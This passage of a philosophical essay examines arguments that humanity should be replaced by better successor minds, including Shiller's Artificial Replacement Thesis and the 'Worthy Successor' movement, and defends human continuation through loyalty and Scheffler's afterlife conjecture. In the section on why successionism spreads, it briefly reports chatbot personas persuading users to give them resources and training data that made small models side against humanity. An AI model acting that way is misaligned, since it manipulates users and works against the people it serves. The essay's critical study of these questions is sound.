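That explains why the arrangement is necessary but offers the builders little. Kant thinks nature aims less at people's comfort than at their having themselves to thank for what they achieve, so a mason can be proud of a wall in a house he will never enter. Yet Kant also says that if people did not have the full development of their capacities as a goal, those capacities would seem mostly "vain and aimless", which makes the worth of the early work depend heavily on where it leads. Kant took the species to be immortal and assumed that the eventual residents would be human. On the stage view they might not be, which adds a further difficulty for the builders.

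The Russian radical Alexander Herzen rejected this way of thinking in *From the Other Shore*, written after the European revolutions of 1848 failed. He asked whether people alive today must serve as caryatids (carved figures used as columns), supporting a floor for others to dance on. A 1979 essay on Herzen in The New York Review of Books describes his book as an attack on the idea that people have a duty to sacrifice themselves or others to a cause such as Progress or Humanity. He thought a goal must be closer at hand, like "the laborer's daily wage, or pleasure in the work performed".

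Herzen's first argument was that nobody can predict the distant future. The thousands who die for the promised happiness of millions are certainly dead, but that happiness may never arrive. Better forecasting would weaken this argument somewhat, but not his second, which was that each period of history has its own purpose. If a thing's purpose were whatever it ends in, the purpose of every life would be death. A speaker in the book's opening dialogue remarks that people think a child's purpose is to grow up merely because it does, when its purpose is to play and enjoy being a child.

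Herzen objected to treating other people as building material for the future, but he did not conclude that people should stop working for it. He supported refugees and radical causes with his own money, and for ten years he and his friend Nikolai Ogaryov published *The Bell*, a newspaper that urged reform in Russia, where he could not return.

A life can be worth living for its own sake and still be too short. A child who dies at eight has had a childhood with its own value, but she has also lost everything that would have come after it. Herzen's idea that every age is complete in itself could be used to argue that ending humanity's age would take nothing away from it and leave nothing to regret, but that argument overlooks this kind of loss.

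Herzen's reply becomes stronger when applied to a succession of minds, because the stages can't all have value only as a means to the next. If they did and the succession never ended, the value would never arrive, since there would always be another stage. If it did end, all the value would be in the last stage, and in Stapledon's novel nearly two billion years of human life would have been worthwhile only for the sake of the people dying on Neptune. A stage that has value in itself probably has it because its members understand things, love each other, make music or try to do right. Human beings already do all of these, if less well than later minds might. Humanity therefore has value in itself too, unless a stage's value depends on some ability that human beings completely lack.

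The same reasoning applies to the past. We would not exist without *Homo erectus*, but it would be absurd to think that its more than a million years of hunting, making tools and raising children were worth nothing until we appeared.

Being part of a valuable whole does not make humanity disposable either. Near the end of *Last and First Men*, the narrator compares the whole human story to a brief piece of music. A theme already played remains part of the piece, so humanity would not have to last forever to contribute to a longer history. But the piece is worse if someone drags the players away halfway through a theme. How one stage gives way to another also affects the whole. A history in which human beings bring up their successors and grow old among them is far better than one in which the successors kill them, even though both have much the same stages.

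Editors often cut good chapters, but they do so because the book is better without them, not because good later chapters have been written. Likewise, someone who wanted to end humanity for the sake of the whole succession of minds would have to show that humanity's continued presence made the whole worse, and the existence of successors would not show that.

Humanity therefore loses only its value as a means when the next stage arrives. If it had no other kind of value, it would be disposable, though its members would still have their own claims against being killed. If it also has value in itself, a better successor does not cancel that value, and G. A. Cohen's argument about cherishing gives people a reason not to trade it away. This leaves open whether a large enough gain could outweigh the loss.

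### Later is not the same as better

Later minds in a succession can be less capable than earlier ones. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes. This casts doubt on Finneron-Burns's suggestion, in a footnote, that the way evolution works would probably give a species that evolved from ours higher capacities. Bostrom describes a possible future in which evolution makes human beings very numerous but unintelligent. Minsky saw no sign that people were getting any cleverer, and wondered whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes.

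Minsky hoped that deliberate design would do better than natural selection because designers can have a goal, but the result depends on what that goal is. Moravec compares machines with invertebrates, reptiles and mammals by what they can sense, do and learn, and a robot could improve in all these ways without becoming any kinder. Sauchelli makes a related point about superintelligence, which he understands as an extreme ability to achieve ends. This ability does not guarantee good ends, and he distinguishes it from "superwisdom".

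Kant believed in progress but admitted that experience reveals "very little" of nature's plan. He compared finding the plan to plotting the sun's path among the stars from the observations then available. So he relied on a more general argument, asking whether it was reasonable to find purpose in all the parts of nature and deny it to the whole. This was a good question in 1784, but Darwin later explained how eyes and wings could come to serve a purpose without anyone having planned them. Purpose in the parts of nature was then much weaker evidence of a plan for the whole.

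Herzen, quoted in an essay in The New York Review of Books, thought it was time to admit that nature and history are full of accident, "of muddle and bungling". Højme goes further and calls progress a myth, drawing on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued in the 1940s that the Enlightenment had turned its own ideals into a new mythology. That is too sweeping if it means that nothing ever improves, since far fewer children die now than in Kant's day. But this improvement depends on clean water, vaccines and better food, all of which people could lose.

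Bostrom is hopeful about what may come after us but does not assume that it will be good. One of the catastrophes he lists is a "whimper", in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared. Anyone who thinks that a particular successor would be better than humanity therefore has to say in what respect, because a later species is not necessarily better than an earlier one. Stapledon's Fifth Men are wiser than any species before them, but their descendants on Venus sink back into barbarism.

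## The argument for giving way to better minds, and the reply from loyalty

The most developed argument for giving way to a successor is about how well its members would live. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than humans, they should bring about humanity's extinction and devote the planet's resources to those creatures. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

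### Shiller's premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have.
2. It will be fairly easy to make these minds without human vices and frailties.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
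4. The planet's resources are finite, and they would produce more well-being if people spent them on artificial creatures.
5. So people should let artificial creatures take humanity's place.

Shiller assumes the first premise and says little in its defence. The traits he has in mind include consciousness, emotion, friendship, creativity and whatever free will humans have. He thinks that if artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, builders could assemble them into a creature that acts as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to conclude that it has experiences too. He finds it reasonable to doubt that machines can be conscious, but warns that the moral question remains, because a better understanding of minds might one day remove that doubt.

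Shiller also assumes the second premise. Natural selection shaped human bodies for survival, not happiness. People age and fall ill, want things they cannot have, and are often cruel to each other. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on, and thinks the new creatures could be wise, caring, good-humoured and always healthy. This may be the most optimistic step in the argument, because nobody knows how to design a trait like good humour directly into a machine. Companies train their AI systems on examples and then find out how the systems behave.

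Shiller does argue for the third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the more widely accepted claim that it is wrong to take a small benefit now if it does far greater harm to future generations. Suppose a country burns all its coal, and two centuries later its people live in a hotter and poorer world. Under a different policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people who suffer would never have existed. The policy has made none of them worse off, yet most of us still think it was wrong.

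People usually distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them by asking whether anyone ends up worse off. In the coal case nobody does, so the only complaint left is that the country chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller points out that people who decline to create a better future make the same choice.

One could reply that burning the coal makes the future worse than it was on course to be, whereas having children as usual leaves it on course. Shiller doubts that the future has a fixed course when so much depends on what people choose. But here the course is fairly obvious, since people will go on having children unless something extraordinary happens. His other argument is harder to answer. Nearly every large policy will help some future people and hurt others, so if only harms counted, people could hardly adopt any policy. This shows that benefits to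 future people count for something, but not that they count as much as harms.

It is also unclear what counts as a "comparatively" low cost. If it means low in relation to the benefit, almost any sacrifice would qualify. Shiller thinks a perpetual utopia may be possible, and a wretched century for everyone now alive would be a small sacrifice compared with millions of years of utopia. He evidently means something gentler, because he says human beings would have to be able to die out in relative comfort. But then the cost has to be low in its own right, and for many people, having no children or grandchildren would not be a low cost.

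Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out imposing the change by force, does not ask anyone to commit suicide, and would not bar anyone from having natural children. Humanity could end because people raised artificial children instead, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and their artificial descendants for company. Shiller says only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He does not say that anyone is obliged to do it, and he allows that people who kept humanity going might be doing nothing wrong.

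### Imperfection, improvement and variety

One of three objections Shiller answers is that human imperfections give life a depth it would otherwise lack, since success brings little satisfaction when failure was impossible. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life but replies that builders could include them by making creatures that die, gamble too much or keep failing at romance. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery, and people do not behave as if they did. Parents, for example, do not teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later.

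Another objection is that people could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks starting afresh would probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed to be repaired. Even perfected human beings would need food, farmland and living space, and artificial creatures might need much less.

The remaining objection is that human beings add variety to the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be much more varied than people, who share one basic body plan and many of the same goals. He adds that humanity has destroyed much natural variety, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more diverse. If variety does require human beings, a token number could live on in small communities.

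Shiller gives up most of the case for extinction itself by allowing this token population. Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 60 each or 50 billion artificial creatures at 90 each.

| Who lives on Earth | Human beings | Artificial creatures | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human beings | 10 billion | None | 600 billion |
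| Only artificial creatures | None | 50 billion | 4,500 billion |
| Mostly artificial creatures | 10 million | 49.95 billion | 4,496.1 billion |

Keeping ten million people would reduce the total by less than a tenth of one per cent. That population is 250 times the highest estimate of what human genetic diversity requires. Anyone who thinks humanity has even modest final value could accept such a small loss to preserve it. On these figures, the argument supports a much smaller humanity but gives hardly any reason for human extinction.

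Most of the gain in the table also comes from the larger population. Ten billion artificial creatures would have a total well-being of 900 billion, only one and a half times the human figure. People who think that adding happy lives doesn't make the world better could still value the higher well-being per life, but the other 40 billion creatures would give them no further reason to replace anyone.

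Shiller says that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one of the assumptions is false. In a footnote he mentions a stronger thesis, which he finds about as plausible, that people should also end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. He thinks wild animals suffer so much that this would be an improvement.

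He suggests that sceptics could deny that people can make artificial minds or know when they have, that human value is replaceable, or that people owe much to future generations. He thinks the last denial is extreme. He cannot easily see what in us would be irreplaceable, except perhaps that we are products of nature, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue.

But something can be irreplaceable even if it has no special features. People who cherish humanity in G. A. Cohen's sense can admit that machines might copy every admirable human trait.

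### From choosing a child to choosing a species

Shiller compares his thesis with the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001 for couples using reproductive medicine. The principle is that people should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. For example, a couple with several embryos should not choose the one that will develop a painful disease. If an artificial child would have a better life than any biological one, Shiller thinks the principle seems to favour the artificial child.

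This depends on which children a couple "could have". Suppose a couple have one healthy embryo of their own, and the clinic offers them a stranger's embryo with slightly better prospects. Few people would think it wrong to decline. If the stranger's embryo counts as a child they could have, the principle is too demanding. If it doesn't, neither, presumably, does an artificial child, and the principle does not support replacement.

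Rueda points out that Savulescu's duty is conditional. It requires people who are going to have a child to choose a particular one, but it does not require anyone to have children. Rueda thinks humanity as a whole meets the condition, because most people believe that it should continue to have descendants. If posthuman lives would be the best ones, Savulescu's reasoning would favour creating posthumans. Rueda quotes a passage in which Savulescu writes that there might be reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

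But humanity has no way to discuss its options and choose its descendants as a couple can. Rueda finds it unclear who would have the larger duty, but suggests it would fall mainly on humanity itself. So if nobody created posthumans, it would be hard to say who had failed, because each couple could truthfully say that their own child made no difference to which species inherited the Earth.

Rueda calls the enlarged duty the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. Under this principle, people must direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than anything before it. Rueda suggests that human extinction might be among posthumanity's best interests, but ultimately finds the principle unattractive and considers a full-blown programme of posthuman evolution ethically flawed. Another problem with appealing to posthumanity's interests is that posthumans, like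 other merely possible people, may never exist and so may never have interests.

### Worthy successors

Since Shiller wrote, replacing humanity has become a cause, and Sigal Samuel describes the movement behind it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", which Samuel explains as an AI so far beyond human beings that we would want it to replace us. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

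*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but whose position still allows future digital species to replace humanity as we know it. As a more extreme case, the paper discusses a 2015 attempt to found Way of the Future, a religion devoted to worshipping a godhead based on AI. In a Vox podcast, Samuel discusses how successionism borrows from older religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. However, similar hopes do not show that the arguments are the same, and Shiller's has no religious premise.

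Press accounts can make the movement sound more uniform than it is. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite the title, Landymore writes only that some of them are "pretty okay with" humanity being replaced or destroyed, which is alarming but not the same as hoping for it.

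Faggella has described the successor as "above man as man is above rodents". This is an odd reason to replace humanity. Most people think human beings matter more than mice, but very few conclude that mice should die out. If a successor were as far above us as we are above mice, it might have a stronger claim to be saved from a burning building, but it would not follow that we should stop having children.

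### Why successionism spreads

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains why ideas like these might catch on. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, and extinction is a frightening one. Successionism relieves all these discomforts because it casts the builders as heroes on the right side of history and promises a good future. It draws on familiar material, including disgust at human cruelty, campaigns against prejudice, a belief in inevitable progress, and Moravec's idea that intelligent machines are our children.

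Kulveit thinks AI systems can also spread softer versions of these ideas. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary-looking training data could make small language models more likely to side with a superior civilisation over humanity.

None of this refutes successionism. Kulveit considers it false and dangerous but mostly sets that question aside to ask why it spreads. An umbrella seller has a motive for forecasting rain, so a hundred umbrella sellers who agree are weaker evidence than a hundred farmers, but it may still rain. Likewise, if many AI developers are at ease with replacement, Kulveit's account is a reason to give their agreement less weight, but it is not an argument against Shiller's premises.

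One reader objected that Kulveit could have written a similar essay about belief in AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Loyalty to humanity can be explained psychologically too, since evolution would probably have favoured people who preferred their own kind, whether or not they were right to.

One of the direct arguments in Kulveit's appendix is that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as if they had shown that the likely successors will be good. Shiller's argument could be misused in this way, because he describes creatures that people have designed to live well, whereas companies racing to sell useful software might produce something very different.

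Kulveit also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI chatbot, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and hardly anyone would want that system to run the future. A more capable system could be far more persuasive without understanding ethics any better, so people who become convinced that they should step aside should ask who convinced them.

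Another argument is that people are far from the limits of human wisdom, individually and collectively. A much wiser humanity choosing to hand over to better minds after careful thought would be very different from humanity drifting into it now. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice successionists would need force or trickery. Shiller excludes force, so his own proposal would have to wait until enough people wanted it.

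### Brothers and aliens

A different reply is possible even if the successors would be better and happier than we are. Suppose someone offers to replace your brother's family line with a newcomer's. Your brother is forgetful and often in a bad mood, and the newcomer would be cleverer, kinder and more cheerful. Nobody would hurt your brother, but he would have no children, and the newcomer's children would eventually get the house. You would refuse without first having to show that your brother was the better man.

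Opponents of successionism often compare humanity to family in this way. They argue that people may care about humanity because it is their own, just as they care about relatives without ranking them against strangers. Someone can accept that an impartial judge would prefer the successors and still feel no obligation to act on that preference.

Loyalty to humanity has to survive reflection, because being natural is not enough to justify it. People also seem to have a natural urge to hurt those who cross them, and most of us try to resist it. Love of family, by contrast, usually survives reflection. People who think hard about it rarely decide that they ought to care as much about every stranger as about their own children, and many of the best things in life would disappear if they did.

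The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to humanity could be defended. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, he rejects the idea of measuring human importance from the point of view of the universe. He thinks there is no such point of view, so people who give special weight to human beings are not making a mistake about how much humans matter to the cosmos. He thinks it would be strange if human beings did not matter especially to us.

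Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens have colonised the Earth and, with full information, judge that they must remove us. He thinks the remaining question is which side you are on, not whether the aliens have weighed everything correctly. Someone who helped them because the outcome would be better might think of this as impartiality, but others could reasonably see that person as a collaborator.

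The philosopher Peter Singer objects that people have heard this question before, in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, where it discourages them from asking whether their own side is right. He has a point, since a soldier in an unjust invasion also has a side, and his loyalty does not make the invasion just. But Williams's human beings only want to keep living where they already live, which makes their loyalty much easier to defend than the soldier's.

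Humanity's survival is easier to defend in Shiller's case than in Williams's in one important way. Williams's aliens already exist, so they may lose something they need if people resist them. Shiller's artificial creatures will exist only if people make them, so deciding not to make them leaves no creature without a home.

### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means favouring one's own species without good reason, much as racists favour their own race. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued with Elon Musk about digital life. Page thought digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He called Musk a speciesist for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. Shiller makes a similar accusation when he compares attachment to our species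 with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

The charge is right about some attitudes. If a machine could suffer, its pain would be as bad as the same pain in a human. Anyone who tormented it because it was "only a machine" would be making the mistake people have often made about animals. But a father who pays for his daughter's music lessons does not think the boy next door matters less. He has a relationship with his daughter that he does not have with the boy, and he can expect the boy's parents to be just as partial to him.

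It is harder to say whether belonging to the same species is a relationship at all. Having the same skin colour is not a relationship, any more than having the same blood group is, and this is partly why racists are wrong when they also claim that they are merely being loyal to their own. Eight billion people, most of whom will never meet, might seem to have no relationship either. If DNA were all they had in common, the comparison with family would be weak.

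People have more in common than that. They depend on strangers' work, inherit each other's inventions and stories, and raise the children who will look after other people's parents. Similar ties hold smaller communities together. Suppose an economist showed that Iceland, which has fewer than half a million people, would support a larger and happier population if Icelanders had no more children and left the island to another nation. Icelanders could refuse without thinking themselves better than anyone, and nobody would call them racists. Historically, racists have more often told smaller peoples to make way for a supposedly superior one.

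The example also shows how loyalty could become a prejudice. Icelanders would be bigots if they let foreign sailors drown, or if they refused to accept a child adopted from Korea as one of them. Their loyalty is to a shared life, which newcomers can join. If loyalty to humanity is similar, it might one day extend to artificial minds that had grown up among people and cared about them. But it would give people no reason to make way for minds that had no part in their shared life.

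A reader commenting on *Alignment and Succession*, a forum essay about the ideology of successionism, argues that once people say what makes things valuable, replacing humanity could turn out to be best by that standard. This is true, and it would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks people must always bring about whatever is most valuable, but loyalty does not depend on that view. The reader also thinks it is too early to reject every possible form of successionism. A loyal person can agree, because loyalty lets people refuse to be replaced without requiring their descendants to refuse as well.

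### What loyalty can and cannot justify

A person with no attachment to humanity would still be entitled to resist being killed, so loyalty adds little to the case for self-defence. It matters more when nobody is under attack and the question is whether people should stand aside. Loyalty then permits them to go on having children, to keep what those children need, and to decline to build minds that would displace them. This weakens the third premise of Shiller's argument, because people may give special weight to their own descendants when deciding how much to do for future generations.

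This permission does not let people take everything. Parents may spend their savings on their own children but may not take another child's dinner. If people create artificial minds that can be harmed, those minds will have claims too, and humans will not be entitled to deprive them of what they need to make room for an ever larger human population. People would have a better case for keeping enough of the Earth to flourish on than for claiming every planet anyone might reach.

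Loyalty also seems to support a permission more clearly than a duty. A man who loves his family does not betray it by having no children. Loyalty to a group can still include wanting it to carry on, and a loyal member of a village choir will probably try to recruit new singers when the old ones retire. But if nobody wants to sing any more, its members can close the choir without disloyalty.

A claim to last forever is even harder to justify by loyalty, because loyalty weakens with distance. Our ancestors ten million years ago were apes who were also the ancestors of chimpanzees. We can be curious about them, even grateful to them, but hardly anyone feels that we share a life with them. Our descendants in ten million years may be just as remote from us. A person today can be loyal to living people, to their children, and perhaps to the next few centuries of their language or town, but loyalty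 to everyone who might live in an endless future is hard to feel.

Humanity does not need such a claim to continue. If people today may refuse, for their children's sake, to give way to better minds, people in the year 3000 may refuse for the sake of their own children.

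## What being valued by successors can preserve

People may be entitled to refuse to make way for better minds, but humanity will probably end one day anyway. If other minds come after it, they might keep our records, perform our music and be glad that we existed. How much that would preserve depends on what people lose when they can no longer expect other humans to live after them.

### A world with nobody after us

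Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife*, approaches this through two thought experiments. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. The first experiment supposes that you will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks we would be dismayed, and that much of what we do would seem less worth doing. Few of us would be indifferent because we won't be there to see it, and we wouldn't add up the joy and the torture that the asteroid will end before deciding whether to be sorry.

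Cancer research is his main example. A researcher knows that a cure may be decades away and will mostly save strangers. Her own mortality does not make the work pointless, but the asteroid nearly does, because the cure will probably never come and, even if it came tomorrow, would help people only briefly. Much other science, political reform and building would suffer in the same way. Novelists and historians might also lose heart, since they write for readers.

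The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which would be enough to explain our horror. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in this world has to die early, but most people have sunk into apathy. The British government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, and people lavish attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler admits that a novel is not evidence, but he finds it plausible that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

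If the conjecture is right, people are less self-centred than they seem. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and governments do not treat this as an emergency. In the infertile world, the same people would die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody would replace them. People would therefore see a catastrophe in the absence of strangers who do not yet exist. Their reaction could be selfish, since the last generation would have nobody to nurse it in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still see a catastrophe if robots took excellent care of the last survivors.

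Losing heart is different from being right to lose heart. Suppose an all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Scheffler expects that we would not think the offers equally good. He infers that we think the value of our activities depends on people actually living after us, not just on our expecting them to. He accepts that we could be wrong about this, particularly about intellectual work.

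### Efforts without posterity

Some years before Scheffler's lectures, Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, argued against the philosopher Ernest Partridge's view that life would be empty and pointless without the idea of posterity. Trisel's reason was that people reach most of their goals, such as graduating, marrying and travelling, while they are alive. Someone who delivers the mail is unlikely to mind whether anyone remembers that work in a thousand years.

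Trisel imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming with pain. Her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. The other people at the well would look at him with disgust and pull her out. Trisel thinks the father has made his wish for things to last part of his standard for what is worth doing. Tolstoy made a similar mistake when he despaired because the world would eventually forget his achievements.

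Scheffler can agree about the girl, because he does not think the importance of relieving severe pain depends on a human future. He makes a similar exception for friendship. Trisel's diagnosis fits an author who wants readers in the year 5000 better than it fits the cancer researcher. She wants fewer people to die of cancer, not to be remembered, and her work can achieve that only if there are people in the future. So many things are worth doing even if humanity has no future, but many ordinary, unselfish projects depend on it having one.

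Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, warns against making the value of human lives depend entirely on the value of later ones. At a dinner party, a mother told him that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. If she is right, nobody has ever flourished. The last human beings will have no children and so will not flourish, which means their parents will not either, and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid only with later investors' money. The same regress follows if human lives have value only when some later human lives do.

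Johnston is not sure that Scheffler holds this view. Scheffler says that things matter now only if humanity has a future, which creates a problem only for the last people. But Johnston doubts that anyone can require only that humanity have a future. A future in which human beings were nothing but placid food for aliens would demoralise him at least as much as no future at all. His solution is that much of life is good whatever follows it. The joy of eating, dancing, talking with friends or understanding something does not need anyone's later approval.

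A simple model, which neither of them uses, shows how the regress can stop. Suppose each generation's activities are worth 50 in themselves, plus half of whatever the next generation's are worth. The last generation's activities are then worth 50, its parents' 75 and its grandparents' 87.5, and the values for earlier generations approach 100. The values would all be zero only if activities were worth nothing in themselves.

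The model may also explain why humanity's end would trouble us so much if it were near and so little if it is billions of years away, a question Scheffler leaves open. Because humanity is not immortal, the last generation loses 50 of the possible 100, but a generation with ten more to follow it loses only about 0.05. If something like this is true, successors matter mainly to the last few generations of humans, and could at most replace the part of the value that depends on someone coming next.

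### Four things successors could do

Scheffler considers non-human successors only in a footnote. He imagines that human beings are about to disappear and that a new species of non-human persons will suddenly appear on Earth. Their existence might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as the survival of humanity. When friends and family outlive us, we can think of the future as a party we had to leave early. He suspects we could not think of a world of non-human persons that way.

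Successors could offer several kinds of consolation. The following division is a reconstruction.

Our successors might remember us, in the sense of knowing that we existed and roughly what we did. William Faulkner, whom Trisel quotes, said that a writer wants to leave a scratch on the wall of oblivion for somebody to see a thousand years later. A list of names and dates would satisfy that wish, but not a composer's wish to have their music heard.

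Successors who valued us might understand what we made, which takes more than remembering us. We remember the people of the Indus Valley civilisation, and archaeologists have collected thousands of inscriptions in their script, but nobody can read them yet.

Successors might carry on our projects. A machine civilisation could finish our physics, but it would have no use for a cure for cancer unless some of its members had bodies like ours. The search for that cure, Scheffler's main example, is therefore one of the projects that successors would be least able to save, because its purpose is to help human beings. The same is true of most medicine and much politics.

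Finally, they might cherish us for our own sake. Cherishing and understanding do not always go together. A conqueror may fill a museum with the art of a people he has wiped out and become the leading authority on it, without wishing they were still alive. A boy may adore his grandmother without understanding her work in crystallography.

| What successors do | Human concern it could meet | What it leaves undone | Would they need experiences? |
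|---|---|---|---|
| Remember us | The fear that every trace of us will vanish | Nobody need grasp what the traces mean | No |
| Understand what we made | The hope of an audience | Unfinished work stays unfinished | Probably, for works that express feelings |
| Carry on our projects | The wish that long efforts should lead somewhere | Projects meant to help human beings lose their purpose | Not for most research |
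| Cherish us | The wish to matter to someone | Nobody gets a longer life | Yes, if cherishing involves feeling something |

Even successors who did all of this would not satisfy some of the strongest human concerns. People want to stay alive and want their children to grow old, and many want grandchildren. A woman who cares about the future mainly because her granddaughter will live in it gets nothing from a museum, however good. Successors also could not give life to the humans who would otherwise have been born.

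### Aliens in the library

*Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, a blog post by the philosopher Neil Levy for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, compares ways humanity could end. In one, an asteroid kills everyone 300 years from now. In another, humans meet space-faring aliens and interbreed with them until no separate human species is left. Levy thinks the second is far better, even if the asteroid kills everyone instantly and painlessly. He then imagines that the asteroid strikes, but alien archaeologists later recover our knowledge from libraries and computers, and it becomes part of a conversation across the galaxy. He likes this less than interbreeding but does not think it would be a catastrophe. He concludes that much of the harm in extinction is the end of our cultural conversation.

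A reader objected that the asteroid is worse only because it is bad for the people it hits. Levy had already removed their suffering, but they still die early, and most of us would prefer intermarriage with aliens to an early death. A fairer test would compare two versions of James's infertile world. In both, everyone lives to old age and the last human dies peacefully. In one, the libraries crumble unread, and in the other, the aliens arrive and read them. The second seems better, and early deaths cannot explain why.

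But the libraries would not preserve a conversation in the full sense, because the aliens could not ask us what we meant or hear us object to their theories. They would read us as we read Plato. We learn from him and argue with him, and it is good that his work survived, but few people would think that its survival makes up for the loss of a living Athens.

The last human beings must also know that the aliens are coming, or the aliens cannot relieve their despair. The last historian might stop writing because she expects no readers, even though she would have had billions. On Scheffler's reasoning about the drug, she would have had good reason to finish the book but no way of knowing it.

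### Heirs as insurance

People might prefer not to rely on visitors. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial heirs as a fallback, mainly for slow disasters that would leave time to build them. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can replace her if she dies. Some heirs would likewise reproduce particular people, using memories stored as stories, images and sounds. A machine-learning system would help choose the traits that all the heirs shared, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for what people like.

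Lavazza and Vilaça expect that these robots would probably not be conscious as we are. They think the robots would preserve only part of the value of the human world, but might later recover the rest by restarting life from its chemical components or speeding up evolution towards beings like us. They also suggest that human knowledge could be a gift to any extraterrestrials who arrived, in which case the robots would have the same role as the librarians in Levy's story.

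The philosopher Walter Glannon questioned whether such beings could be a source of value. In their reply to him, Lavazza and Vilaça call the heirs "active witnesses" to the valuable things that humans did. But a witness is useful only if there is somebody to tell, and there would be nobody if no conscious being ever came to Earth or evolved there. The case for unconscious heirs therefore depends heavily on the chance that they would eventually find or produce someone who could understand what they had kept.

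Alexandre Erler, the critic who compared unconscious successors to sleepwalkers, also argues in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He adds that the insurance would be least reliable against a hostile superintelligence, which might take the computers the heirs needed. If people had friendly machines strong enough to stop it, those machines could presumably save humanity too.

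Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, accept the comparison with insurance and answer that people can try to prevent extinction while also preparing heirs in case prevention fails. They concede that a machine that blindly carried out orders would not preserve the value of human beings. They suggest, among other things, building hybrids of electronics and lab-grown human brain tissue, which might bring the heirs closer to consciousness.

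This would be an odd kind of insurance, because every policyholder would be dead. Life insurance is a closer comparison than fire insurance, because it pays someone else. But people buy it to make their families better off, and it is unclear that unconscious heirs could be better off at all. Conscious heirs could be, but people would owe them something in return. It would be wrong to create beings who could suffer and leave them on a ruined planet merely to look after our files.

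Another worry is that the heirs would admire us only because we had told them to. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler suggested that machines could carry human values into the remotest future. Trisel replies that if we program machines to recite our writings and then clap, we are applauding ourselves. Parents also teach their children what to admire, but a woman whose mother taught her to love Schubert could have decided that he was dull, so we regard her love of his music as her own. Lavazza and Vilaça want to give the heirs some freedom of behaviour so that they can cope with a changed environment. If that freedom extended to their opinions, the heirs might judge much of our work worthless, but their praise for the rest would mean more.

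### Storing and valuing

A library can preserve love poems without valuing them. For Scheffler, someone who values a thing normally sees reasons to preserve it, believes it is valuable, is open to various emotions about it and experiences those emotions as deserved.

A robot curator might have no experiences and still notice damp in the archive and divert power from its own repairs to dry the shelves. It might compare two minor poets, change its mind about which is better, and explain why. This curator would do more than store the poems. Unlike a library building with a leaking roof, it would treat the state of the archive as a reason to act, and perhaps it would have something like beliefs about what is worth saving.

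Whether the curator values the poems depends mainly on what emotions are. On one view, fear for the archive is a state that directs attention to a danger and changes one's plans, and the curator could be in such a state. On another view, fear has to feel like something. A curator that felt nothing would then do much of what a person who valued the poems would do, but would not value them in Scheffler's full sense.

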